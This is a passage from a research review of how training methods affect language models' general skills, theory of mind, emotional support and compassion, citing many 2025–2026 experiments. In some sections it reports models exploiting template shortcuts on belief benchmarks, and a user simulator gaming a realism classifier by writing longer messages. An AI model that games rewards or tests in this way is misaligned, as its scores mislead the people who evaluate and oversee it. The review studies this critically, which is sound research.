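Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether better math comes with better or worse performance elsewhere. They tested more than 20 released reasoning models on math, on other reasoning tasks such as coding and medical questions, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. To compare models, they divided the average relative gain on one group of benchmarks by the average relative gain on math:

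$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{non}}}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{non}}$ is the average gain on the tasks that need little reasoning, and each gain is a fraction of the original score. If a model improves by 20 percent on math and 5 percent on the other tasks, the index is 25. A negative index means the model got better at math but worse at the other tasks.

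All nine supervised models in their detailed comparison had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 math problems, once by RL, using GRPO with a reward based on checking the answer, and twice by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model. Only one of the two sets of solutions included long reasoning.

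The table gives some of the results from 2025. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as how long things usually take.

| Training | MATH500 | IFEval | MC-TACO | Drift on math | Drift on tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 60.4 | 69.2 | 67.7 | – | – |
| RL | 87.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 8.5 | 36.9 |
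| Supervised, long reasoning | 85.0 | 42.3 | 38.2 | 19.2 | 38.2 |
| Supervised, short reasoning | 77.2 | 41.4 | 66.1 | 21.4 | 113.7 |

RL on math left the model's other abilities intact or slightly improved them, while supervised training on the same problems badly damaged instruction following. The RL model's index for tasks outside math was 29.3, but about 88 percent of its average gain on those tasks came from one benchmark, on which the base model had scored only 10 percent. Without that benchmark, the index would be about 5, so it is fairer to say that RL on math did no harm to other abilities than that it transferred to them.

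Answer format may also explain some of the damage from supervised training. Both supervised models scored between 2 and 4 percent on a benchmark that asks whether a piece of text is factual or made up. Guessing should score far higher, so the models probably answered in a form that the scoring program didn't recognize.

### What the drift measurements show

Huan and colleagues measured *drift* by recording the model's internal activity at every layer and reducing it to the two directions in which it varied most. They averaged the positions over all layers to get one point for the model before training and one for the model after. Drift is the distance between these points.

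RL produced the least drift in the controlled experiment, but drift doesn't track the loss of ability very well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the models trained with RL and with supervised training on long reasoning drifted almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2), yet one kept its ability to follow instructions and the other lost more than a third of its instruction-following score. Because the drift measure is based on the two main directions, it could also miss the loss of something small, and the circuitry for kindness might be small.

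The models' outputs give clearer evidence. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after math RL and 0.283 after supervised training on short reasoning. For scale, a model that went from choosing a kind phrase over a curt one 75% of the time to 66% of the time would show a divergence of about 0.019 on that choice. An average that low means math RL left most word choices on unrelated prompts nearly unchanged, although a few could still have changed a good deal.

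One of those prompts asks for a resignation email to the user's boss. Huan and colleagues checked how highly the base model would have ranked each word in the trained models' responses. The ranking differed for 14 words in the RL model's response and 158 in the supervised model's, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a worked solution.

RL also had the advantage of a lower learning rate in this experiment, one-fiftieth of the rate used for supervised training. RL made about four times as many updates, but supervised training could still have moved a weight roughly 12 times as far if the updates kept pushing it in the same direction. The difference in learning rate may therefore account for some of the drift and forgetting.

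The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds comparisons and now identifies on-policy training, rather than RL itself, as the key mechanism, whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that data from the model itself is what limits forgetting.

Supervised training may also be less harmful than these results suggest. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance outside the training domain can fall at first and then recover if training continues, so some apparent failures come from stopping too early. Nobody has shown that kindness follows the same course, but if it does, a test in the middle of training could exaggerate the permanent loss.

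### Training on code

The base models in Yin and colleagues' experiment became much better at code without training on it, so the experiment doesn't show how code training affects other abilities. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained models by RL on code, math and puzzles. Code training improved coding but made the models worse at math, and the effect was larger for the base model than for the version that had already learned to follow instructions.

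By contrast, training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth, improved math but made coding worse. So even tasks with verifiable rewards can interfere with one another. Although the puzzles involve people who lie, a model solves them by logic, and considering why someone lies doesn't help.

### What the chat and instruction scores leave out

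A high AlpacaEval score means that a judge model rated single replies highly. Earning that rating may require working out what a user meant, but clear structure, confidence and useful detail can also raise the score. Chat training still led when the researchers corrected the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting (77.0 versus 62.8 percent), so those two features don't explain its advantage. Confidence and flattery might explain it, since the correction doesn't cover them.

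The single reply is a serious limitation for human modeling. In one chat prompt, a teacher who needs help with a science project asks, "Can I give you more information so you can help me better?" In a real conversation, the model could say yes and the teacher could describe the class. In this training, the conversation ends after the model's reply, so a question can earn reward only if the reward model scores questions highly, and there is no response from the teacher to show whether the model understood.

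Instruction-following scores leave out even more. The resignation email prompt also requires a title in double angle brackets, and IFEval checks only for the brackets, so an email that insults the boss would score as well as a tactful one. RL on math can therefore make a model more or less tactful without changing its IFEval score.

Neither Yin and colleagues nor Huan and colleagues tested theory of mind or measured any disposition toward people. The experiments on compassion and honesty discussed later in this report measure dispositions directly.

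### Theory of mind after reasoning training

Nobody seems to have published a study that trains one model on math or code alone and tests its theory of mind and empathy before and after. Several studies compare finished models instead.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) used psychological experiments, including a new one, to test reasoning models trained with RLVR. It proposes that these models outperform their base models because they cope better with variations in a task, not because they reason about minds in a new way. This fits the idea that math and code exercise the general record-keeping needed to follow stories like Tom's, but it also fits the simpler idea that the models make fewer careless mistakes.

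*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), by contrast, finds that the reasoning ability of reasoning models may not help with theory of mind, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improves their scores. Models without reasoning training improved when prompted to work step by step, so some reasoning helps, but too much seems to hurt.

The test format also mattered. On the HiToM benchmark, which asks what one character thinks another believes, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did much better when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the original scores evidently understated the models' ability. If a model does worse on a multiple-choice test after math training, it could therefore have picked up a habit of reasoning toward the listed answers without losing its understanding of people.

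These comparisons give no sign that heavy training on verifiable tasks destroys theory of mind. They can't show what protected it, because released reasoning models get other training beyond their base models besides math and code, and some of it may have involved conversations.

There is slightly more evidence about the opposite direction. *RLVER* (2025) reports that a model kept strong general reasoning after RL on simulated users' emotional reactions. The next experiments examine this kind of training more closely.

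Filling the gap would take fairly little computing time. Yin and colleagues' main runs took about three hours each on eight graphics processors, and their design already separates prompts from rewards. The experiment should start from a model that can already converse, as their Llama run did, because a base model's gains from learning to answer at all could hide a loss of understanding. It should also include the social questions both with and without answer options.

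## Training experiments: theory-of-mind questions and simulated users

Developers can also reward a model directly for understanding people. The simplest way is to train it on a theory-of-mind test, where the model reads a story, answers a question about what a character believes, and gets a reward if the answer is right. A more elaborate way is to have the model talk to a simulated person and reward it according to how the conversation turns out. Both kinds of training raise scores, but it is hard to tell whether the model has learned about people or only about the test or the simulator.

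### Rewarding correct answers about beliefs

*TOM-RL* (2025), an early experiment, reported that after RL on 3,200 questions, a model with 7 billion weights scored 84.5 percent on HiToM, ahead of much larger models such as GPT-4o, and that the ability carried over to datasets the model hadn't seen. HiToM's stories come from templates in which characters enter and leave rooms and move objects. A first-order question might ask where Ana thinks the beans are, and a second-order question might ask where Ana thinks Ben thinks they are. The questions go up to the fourth order.

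Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested how far such gains carry over. They took 900 training questions from each of three datasets: HiToM, FANToM (conversations that characters join and leave, missing parts) and ExploreToM (false-belief stories generated to be difficult for language models). They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of the seven possible combinations of one, two or three datasets, and used a fourth dataset, OpenToM, only for testing.

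The table gives some of the scores in percent. The untrained model reasoned step by step before answering.

| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 |

Each model improved greatly on the datasets it trained on and hardly at all on the others. Across all seven combinations, OpenToM scores stayed between 56.9 and 61.8 percent. The untrained model scored 59.2 percent, and with about 600 test questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The gain also disappeared when the question format changed. The model trained on FANToM answered more than 90 percent of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly, but when it had to list the characters who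 knew something in the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9 percent, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0.

A revised version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), adds that scores on held-out benchmarks sometimes rise, but at unpredictable points in training and without a matching rise on the others. A researcher who checked only one held-out benchmark and kept the best checkpoint could therefore wrongly report that the training had transferred.

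Oddly, training made the model better at HiToM's fourth-order questions than at its first-order ones. The untrained model got 65.8 percent of the first-order questions right and 34.2 percent of the fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3 percent on the first order and 94.2 percent on the fourth, which it had not been trained on. A model that had learned to reason about beliefs should still do worse when it has to track four people's beliefs instead of one person's, so Sarangi and Salam concluded that this model had found a pattern in the templates.

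### A shortcut, step by step

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified such a pattern in HiToM. The answer is nearly always the object's location when the first person named in the question left the room. This rule gets 95 percent of all questions right and 99 percent of the third- and fourth-order ones.

In an invented story of this type, Ana, Ben and Carla are in a kitchen and the beans are in a crate. Ana leaves. Ben moves the beans to a drawer and leaves, and Carla then moves them to a jar. The question is where Ana thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks the beans are, and the answer is the crate. To work this out properly, a model has to notice that all three were together with the beans in the crate when Ana left, and that she knows of nothing that would have changed anyone's mind since.

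With the shortcut, the model finds the first name in the question, Ana, then finds the sentence in which she leaves and reports where the beans were at that point. The answer is again the crate, reached without considering Ben or Carla.

The shortcut fails if Ben leaves first. Suppose he leaves while the beans are in the crate, and Ana then moves them to the drawer and leaves too. Ana knows that Ben missed the move, so she thinks he believes the beans are still in the crate, but the shortcut gives the drawer as the answer. A dataset with many such stories would penalize the shortcut. In HiToM, the shortcut works so often that a model gains almost nothing by considering anyone's beliefs, so the value of human modeling is close to zero even though every question is about a mind. The shortcut is most reliable on higher-order questions, which would also explain why the trained model did best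 on the hardest ones.

Zhong and colleagues searched for shortcuts in eight datasets. They showed a language model a sample of questions, asked it to suggest rules for answering them, wrote each rule as a small program and ran it on other questions. A dataset failed if some rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if superficial features such as the length of an answer option predicted which option was right. HiToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and the older ToMi failed. In ExploreToM, two rules together answer 87 percent of the questions correctly. One answers questions about rooms with the only room in the story, or the most emphasized one, and the other answers questions about containers with the last container mentioned. In one type of FANToM question, an option stating that the text does not provide the information is never correct.

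All three of Sarangi and Salam's training datasets are on that list, but OpenToM passed. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that RL on questions with shortcuts teaches models to use those shortcuts, and weaker evidence that RL can't teach theory of mind.

Training on such questions may even do harm. When Zhong and colleagues used RL to train the same 7-billion-weight model on ExploreToM, its score there rose from 62.0 to 94.3 percent, but its HiToM score fell from 43.6 to 35.3. Supervised training had almost the same effect, so the problem seems to come from the questions rather than from RL. HiToM has its own shortcut, so the lower score is weak evidence that the model lost understanding. Still, a developer who added ExploreToM to training to protect a model's understanding of people could end up rewarding the model for finding the last container in a story.

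### Training without the known shortcuts

The same researchers then trained models on datasets that had passed. In one of OpenToM's attitude questions, for instance, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, but Grant moves them away. The model has to say how Matthew feels about this. ToMATO consists of conversations with questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge.

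| Training (7-billion-weight model) | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 67.5 |
| Supervised, on the correct answers | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| RL, answering at once | 78.7 | 86.9 |
| RL, reasoning before answering | 89.1 | 90.0 |

Letting the model reason during RL added 10.4 points on OpenToM and 3.1 on ToMATO. RL that rewarded immediate answers did worse than supervised training, so the advantage came from combining RL with reasoning. The comparison may slightly overstate that advantage, because RL used a learning rate 20 times as high and the supervised training data included no worked reasoning.

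To check whether the models relied on undiscovered shortcuts, the researchers reversed the correct answers by making small changes to the stories, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the model trained by RL with reasoning dropped from 89.1 to 81.2 percent, while the supervised model dropped from 83.1 to 66.0 percent. RL with reasoning seems to have made the model more sensitive to the details that determine what a character feels.

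Transfer to other datasets was modest. After RL with reasoning on OpenToM alone, the model's ExploreToM score rose from 62.0 to 71.0 percent, but simple rules score even higher on ExploreToM, so the rise may not reflect understanding. The model's ToMATO score rose from 67.5 to 70.4 percent, which is better evidence, though this 2.9-point gain is much smaller than the 22.5 points gained by training on ToMATO itself. Supervised training on OpenToM lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8 percent, so RL transferred better than supervised training did.

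Whether RL with reasoning beat supervised training also depended on the type of question. On ToMATO, it scored 3.6 points higher on intentions and 3.3 points higher on desires, but 1.2 points lower on emotions, which matter more for consoling a customer.

### Does later work meet the objection?

In *ToM-Synth*, Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to using evaluation benchmarks as training data. They built 6,912 structured social situations, generated 27,648 questions from them, and trained models of several families and sizes on those questions with RL. Scores rose on benchmarks of theory of mind, emotional intelligence and social common sense, and also in math, science and logic.

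This answers much of the objection, because a model can't learn a benchmark's peculiar shortcuts from questions written independently of it. But the gains in math suggest that the model may have learned only to read carefully and finish its answers. Training on almost anything can teach that, as chat training did for math in Yin and colleagues' experiments. The missing comparison is an equal amount of RL on logic puzzles. If the social questions raised social scores by much more than the puzzles did, the model would probably have learned something specific to people.

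In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write an if-then rule before answering. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker secretly swaps in almond milk. The model might write that if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will use it for the customer's latte. Writing rules raised average accuracy by 7.2 points over free reasoning, but the researchers trained and tested within each benchmark. For the 7-billion-parameter model, rules added about 11 points on HiToM and ToMi, which have known shortcuts, compared with 4.6 on OpenToM and 0.3 on a fourth benchmark. Writing short rules may simply make a model better at finding the rules that solve the dataset.

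*ZenGen* (2026) reports gains on five benchmarks of social understanding from combining supervised training, imitation of a stronger teacher's judgments on the model's own outputs, and RL scored with rubrics. The combination makes it hard to say what RL contributed.

RL with reasoning can probably improve a small model's answers to theory-of-mind questions if the questions are good enough. The evidence that it builds a general ability to understand minds is much weaker.

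### A conversation with a hidden goal

A model can know what somebody believes and still not act on it. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* that merely prompting models to write down the other person's mental state between turns made them better at reaching their goals in role-played social situations. The researchers then trained a model to produce the descriptions that helped most, judging this by simulating how the dialogue would continue. The most helpful description may not be the most accurate. If assuming that everybody is in a hurry leads to quick agreements, this training favors the assumption whether or not it is true.

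In RL with simulated users, the model has to find out what someone wants by talking to them. In an invented airline task in the style of τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. It receives instructions that the first model can't see: the customer wants the earliest flight on Friday, will pay up to $100 more for it, and mentions this only if asked. The customer opens with "I need to change my flight". The model looks up the booking with a tool and asks whether price or time matters more. After the customer answers, the model searches for flights, proposes one, and changes the booking once the customer agrees. τ-bench's usual database check then returns 1 or 0.

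Training runs several conversations with the same hidden goal and converts the results into advantages, as in GRPO. Every message in a conversation gets the same advantage, so if a good opening question precedes a bad booking, training discourages both.

Zhao and colleagues designed their scoring of customer reactions to solve this problem. They divide each conversation into segments, each containing everything the agent does between two customer messages, and give segment $q$ of conversation $k$ the advantage

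$$A_{k,q} = A^{\text{outcome}}_k + \lambda\,A^{\text{reaction}}_{k,q}$$

The first term comes from the database check. The second, weighted by $\lambda$ (at most 0.5), compares the customer's next reaction with those at the same point in the other conversations. Suppose two of eight conversations succeed, which gives outcome advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. After the agent's first segment, four of the simulated customers supply what the agent asked for and four ask what it meant, so the reaction advantages are 1 and −1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a clear opening in a failed conversation gets −0.08 instead of −0.58, and a confusing opening in a successful one gets 1.23 instead of 1.73. If all eight conversations fail, the database check provides no signal, but training still favors the clear openings.

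With each message, the simulator outputs a label for what its reaction means, such as "confirm" or "challenge-solution". The agent never sees these labels.

### What the airline and retail training achieved

The experiment trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, first on example conversations and then by RL on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the customer. The baseline used the same RL with only the database check. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs for the RL rows. The last column averages nine test domains from τ-bench and its successors.

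| Model and training | Airline | Retail | Telecom (τ²-Bench) | Nine domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 20.0 | 47.0 | 4.4 | 22.2 |
| 8B, examples only | 14.0 | 39.1 | 2.6 | 22.7 |
| 8B, RL on outcomes | 28.0 | 52.2 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| 8B, RL on outcomes and reactions | 37.3 | 43.8 | 41.2 | 40.6 |
| 14B, untrained | 12.0 | 59.1 | 2.6 | 26.6 |
| 14B, examples only | 14.0 | 49.6 | 1.8 | 25.4 |
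| 14B, RL on outcomes | 36.0 | 58.3 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| 14B, RL on outcomes and reactions | 38.0 | 56.5 | 83.6 | 52.7 |

RL with simulated customers clearly helped, and adding credit for reactions raised the average score by another 5.9 points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger one. For the larger model, nearly all of that extra gain came from the two telecom domains, and the average over the other seven domains rose only from 43.7 to 44.0. On τ-bench's retail tasks, credit for reactions lowered both models' scores, and the larger model did no better after either kind of RL than before training.

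Telecom customers have to change settings on their own phones, so an agent helping them benefits especially from noticing whether they are following. The improvement on telecom tasks is more impressive because RL had included none. In a single run of the smaller model, assigning the reactions random signs removed the telecom gain, so the gain depended on whether the reactions were positive or negative. But an agent could also get better reactions through a fixed habit, such as giving one clear instruction at a time, without modeling the particular customer.

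Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the advantage holds in a different setting, Pare-Bench, where an agent has to anticipate what a phone user wants and offer help. Credit for reactions raised success from 6.3 to 10.5 percent for the smaller model and from 10.5 to 13.3 percent for the larger. Out of 143 scenarios, the smaller model succeeded in six more and the larger in four more. All of these results come from simulated users, so the agents may have learned good customer service or only how to move a simulated conversation along.

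### How far simulated users resemble people

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) show in *MIMESIS* that simulated customers can be much easier for an agent to serve than real people. An agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6 percent of τ-bench conversations with real people. When any of three leading commercial models played the customer, it succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4 percent, with less than half as many failures. This gap fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulated customers are too forthcoming and cooperative. When small pretrained models played the customer, the agent's success rate was about 15 percentage points lower than with people.

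Phan and colleagues therefore trained their own simulator. They first trained it to predict users' messages in real conversations with assistants. They then trained it on conversations in which people had also reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply, which taught it to write a private thought before each message. Finally, they used RL to reward it for behaving like real users in 13 ways that make an agent's work harder, such as keeping a criterion to themselves or not answering a clarifying question.

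The researchers froze this simulator, used it to train agents by RL in eight environments, and compared them with agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both groups with nine other simulators, and the agents trained on the purpose-built simulator did better with every one. This is the strongest evidence so far that such training can teach agents something beyond the habits of one simulator. However, all nine test users were still language models, and they may share faults that comparing them would not reveal.

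Few experiments test the trained assistants with people. Phan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Suh and colleagues that kept the training procedure fixed, varied only the simulator, and tested the resulting assistants with 283 people as well as with other simulators. This design distinguishes what an assistant learned about people from what it learned about a simulator better than any comparison of benchmark scores does.

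*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem with simulated users. Ordinary assistants playing users follow their instructions but don't sound like people. Only 10.2 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conversations passed as natural. Models trained to imitate users sound right but stray from the task. The researchers' own simulator, UserLM-2.0, stayed on task and sounded natural in 46.2 percent of conversations, compared with 14.1 percent for the best earlier simulator.

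One of their failed attempts points to a risk in training an agent on a frozen simulator. They rewarded their simulator when a small network, trained to tell real users from simulated ones, classified it as real. Within 75 training steps, the simulator was getting the maximum reward by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns, which isn't how people behave. The researchers fixed this by retraining the network every 25 steps. A frozen simulated customer is much more complex than that network, but it also stays the same while the agent searches for whatever works on it.

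### Training on emotional support

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, used a simulated person's feelings as the reward instead of a database check. Their 2,222 scenarios cover four tasks: comforting someone in distress, holding a boundary under pressure, regaining trust after the model's own mistake, and building rapport with a stranger. They kept 213 of the scenarios for testing.

The simulator tracks two numbers from 0 to 100, one for the person's negative emotion and one for their relationship with the model. Each scenario has a starting value, a realistic target and a failure value for both. When a number $x$ moves toward its target, its score is

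$$f = \frac{x_{\text{final}} - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{start}}}$$

with a maximum of 1. Movement toward the failure value gives a negative score by a similar formula. Suppose an angry person starts at 75 with a target of 30 and ends at 48, which scores 0.6. Their trust starts at 10 with a target of 50 and ends at 26, which scores 0.4. The conversation's reward is the average, 0.5, or 50 on the scale the researchers use for their results.

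They also give a bonus to each reply that calms the person more than the average reply in the same conversation, and a penalty to each reply that calms them less. The bonuses and penalties in a conversation add up to zero, so they change how credit is divided among the replies but not the total.

| Model | Training simulator (Qwen3-Max) | Unseen simulator (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | −22.4 | −23.7 |
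| Qwen3-8B, after | +22.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, before | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, after | +28.7 | +18.9 |

Before training, the smaller model tended to leave people feeling worse. Its average score in the comfort scenarios rose from −43.3 before training to +43.5 after. RL without credit for individual replies raised its overall score only to −4.9. The boundary scenarios were the hardest, and even the full method brought the smaller model's score there only to +0.2.

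Both models also improved on two outside tests. On SAGE, in which a third simulator plays someone seeking support, each gained about 12 points. On EQBench3, a test of social reasoning that Claude Opus 4.6 graded, the smaller model rose from 73.5 to 80.1 and the larger one from 74.3 to 84.5.

The emotional-support training did little harm to the models' other skills. On AIME 2025, a difficult math competition, the smaller model fell from 70.0 to 67.9 percent and the larger one from 73.3 to 69.6. The competition has only 30 problems, so each drop amounts to about one problem or less. On a set of short coding problems, the smaller model rose from 86.0 to 87.8 percent and the larger one stayed at 89.0. Scores for science questions and instruction following fell by less than a point. So at this scale, a developer could add emotional support to a training mix with little loss in math or coding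 performance. The experiment doesn't show that emotional-support training would protect a model's treatment of people during a long training run on math.

### People or the simulator?

When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used as a simulator in training, played the person, the smaller model kept about 90 percent of its improvement (40.3 of 44.8 points), but the larger model kept only about half (13.1 of 25.3). This may be because the smaller model began with faults that any listener would dislike, while the larger one had fewer such faults to correct and more room to adapt to the training simulator's preferences.

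Each simulator favored its own model. Among 15 untrained models, Qwen3-Max ranked third when it also played the people and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played them. For the trained 8-billion-weight model, switching to the unseen simulator lowered scores most in the comfort and rapport scenarios, by 9.1 and 8.2 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that simulators may differ more over what counts as warm than over whether a model has admitted a mistake. If so, training in comfort and rapport, the skills closest to kindness, depends most on which simulator the model practiced with.

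The researchers checked their simulators against people. Human judges talked to pairs of models in the same scenarios and chose the one that handled the situation better, giving more than 4,000 judgments. Their ranking of the 15 models correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking and at 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The remaining differences were partly about the models' manner. Judges ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, while Qwen3-Max ranked it fourth, and sampled conversations suggested that judges liked the way it put itself on the user's side with phrases such as "let's figure this out together".

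But those 15 models had never trained on the simulator that ranked them. A simulator's rankings can stop matching people's once RL trains a model to score well on that simulator, just as the small network stopped distinguishing real users from simulated ones after 75 steps. The human comparisons didn't include the trained models. Adding them would be a fairly cheap way to test whether people also feel better after talking to the model trained to comfort users simulated by Qwen3-Max.

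## Training experiments: what happens to compassion, honesty and care for users

A model can learn to comfort simulated people without caring about them any more than it did before, so researchers who want to know how training affects a disposition have to measure the disposition itself. Few have done so. Seawell and colleagues measured compassion toward animals. They started with a copy of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, that had gone through *mid-training* on 3,000 synthetic documents promoting such compassion. Mid-training is further training on selected documents between pretraining and post-training. The researchers then trained copies of this model on either general helpfulness or coding and tested how much compassion was left.

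### Compassion after helpfulness and coding training

Some copies got supervised training on 5,000 example answers. The helpfulness examples came from Dolly, a collection of everyday requests such as brainstorming and summarizing, and the coding examples came from another collection, Magicoder. Other copies got RL with GRPO on 1,500 prompts, with three attempts per prompt. The coding prompts again came from Magicoder, but the helpfulness prompts came from a different collection, so a flaw in Dolly couldn't explain both results.

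The main test, ANIMA, consists of questions in which animals' interests are at stake, often without the user mentioning them. In one, the manager of an Australian cattle and sheep property wants to deal with several hundred wild horses that trample saplings and drain the water supply. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, passes or fails each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it considers the animals' interests or offers less harmful alternatives. The supervised helpfulness model recommended culling and fencing, gave a price per head and scored zero. The supervised coding model also suggested that culling might work best, but it mentioned humane methods, fertility control and adoption, and got full marks.

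A second test, MORU, covers moral questions more broadly and includes many about people. In one of these questions, the user repeatedly snaps at a grandmother with dementia who keeps asking the same things. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Training after the compassion documents | ANIMA, English | MORU, English | MORU, three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 58.0 | – |
| Supervised, helpfulness | 35.7 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
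| Supervised, coding | 65.2 | 71.9 | 51.2 |
| GRPO, helpfulness | 15.4 | – | 28.0 |
| GRPO, coding | 30.3 | – | 25.9 |

Supervised training on coding raised the compassion score by 5 points, but this could be chance, since the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 15. Supervised training on helpfulness clearly reduced the score. With GRPO, training on coding removed half of the original score, and training on helpfulness removed three quarters.

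The difference from supervised training also appeared in other languages, although all the later training was in English. On 84 non-English questions, the coding model scored 48.6 percent and the helpfulness model 22.9 percent, compared with 38.6 percent before either kind of training. So the helpfulness examples did more than replace a few English phrases.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The GRPO scores probably come from the 30 English questions, according to the paper's text and an appendix. The summary table labels them as results on the full set of 114 questions in many languages, but according to the appendix, the coding model's evaluation covered only five questions besides those 30. With so few questions, the 15-point gap between the GRPO models is uncertain. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 26 points.

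The two GRPO runs also used different reward models, one from OpenAssistant for helpfulness and one from Skywork for coding. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that either the prompts or the reward model could have caused the gap. The coding run was also not RLVR, because a reward model scored the code. Unit tests check only whether the program works, but a reward model can also give higher scores to answers with a certain tone or length, and the trained model may carry that style over into its answers about horses.

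Some of the lost score probably has little to do with compassion. ANIMA includes control questions that check whether a model limits its concern to things that might plausibly be sentient. The supervised helpfulness model fell from 56 to 22 percent on these, while the coding model rose to 78 percent. In a small sample, about a tenth of the helpfulness model's outputs were garbled. Asked how to treat a distressed colleague blamed by everyone for losing a client, it gave a nonsensical answer about "overjustification-rationalized-overconcern" and scored zero.

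The GRPO models may have a similar problem. On the three-language version of MORU, both scored about half as high as the supervised models. If a model gets worse at all moral questions, its low compassion score may partly reflect generally worse answers.

MORU is also the best measure of how the models treat people, but its results are inconsistent. On the same 67 English questions, the supervised coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points in one evaluation and by 2.8 points in another, and the smaller gap could easily have been chance. The first evaluation asked each question five times and the second asked three times, which can hardly explain so large a difference. Across three languages, coding had no advantage after either kind of training. The experiment therefore offers reasonable evidence that helpfulness training harmed compassion toward animals more than coding training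 did, but hardly any evidence that the same is true for people.

The compassion in this experiment was also new, since nearly all of the model's concern for animals came from 3,000 documents. Models learn kindness toward people from an enormous amount of human writing, so that kindness may be much harder to erode.

### What this does to the protection argument

Compassion fell by half during the short coding run, even though the training penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. There was therefore a loss for social training to prevent. The drop was much faster than the decay and drift calculations predict for an unused disposition, so something about the training must have actively reduced compassion or the model's ability to express it.

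Training on ordinary requests didn't prevent the loss, and a larger one followed. This is evidence against the idea that chat keeps a model kind just because it involves people. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that tasks requiring a model to understand a particular person keep it kind, because nobody measured how much the helpfulness reward depended on such understanding. Dolly includes summarizing and extracting information, which may require no more understanding of people than coding does.

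Seawell and colleagues favor the explanation that helpfulness and compassion compete for the same representations, but they didn't look inside the models. A simpler explanation is the reward itself. The human preference data used to train a reward model probably contains few cases where people rewarded an unrequested remark about animal suffering. The property manager who wants to get rid of the horses may prefer the answer that gives a price per head. If the reward model has learned this preference, GRPO directly lowers the probability of compassionate remarks, which is the reversal mechanism described earlier.

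The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the tasks compete, a developer should keep conversations away from the values worth preserving. If the reward is the cause, the developer can keep the conversations and change what gets a high score.

### An earlier experiment that disagrees

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, also trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion, then applied either supervised training or GRPO. Supervised training greatly reduced compassion, but GRPO did not, even though it used the same OpenAssistant reward model as the helpfulness run in the later experiment, where compassion fell by three quarters. The experiments used different prompts and different numbers of documents, and either difference might explain the conflicting results. Until somebody repeats both experiments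 under the same conditions, it is too strong to conclude that RL on helpfulness destroys compassion.

In the earlier work, the base model scored 10.2 percent on an older, 26-question version of ANIMA without any compassion documents, and generic supervised training raised this to between 17 and 20 percent. The later helpfulness run's 15.4 percent is therefore about what you would expect from a model that had never seen the documents, although the two versions of the test aren't strictly comparable.

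Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared two ways of teaching compassion to the version of Llama that already followed instructions. They trained one group of models on documents, such as a grant proposal about calming cats in animal hospitals, and the other on questions with compassionate answers.

| Further training on ordinary instructions | Taught with documents | Taught with questions and answers |
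|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2 | 51.7 |

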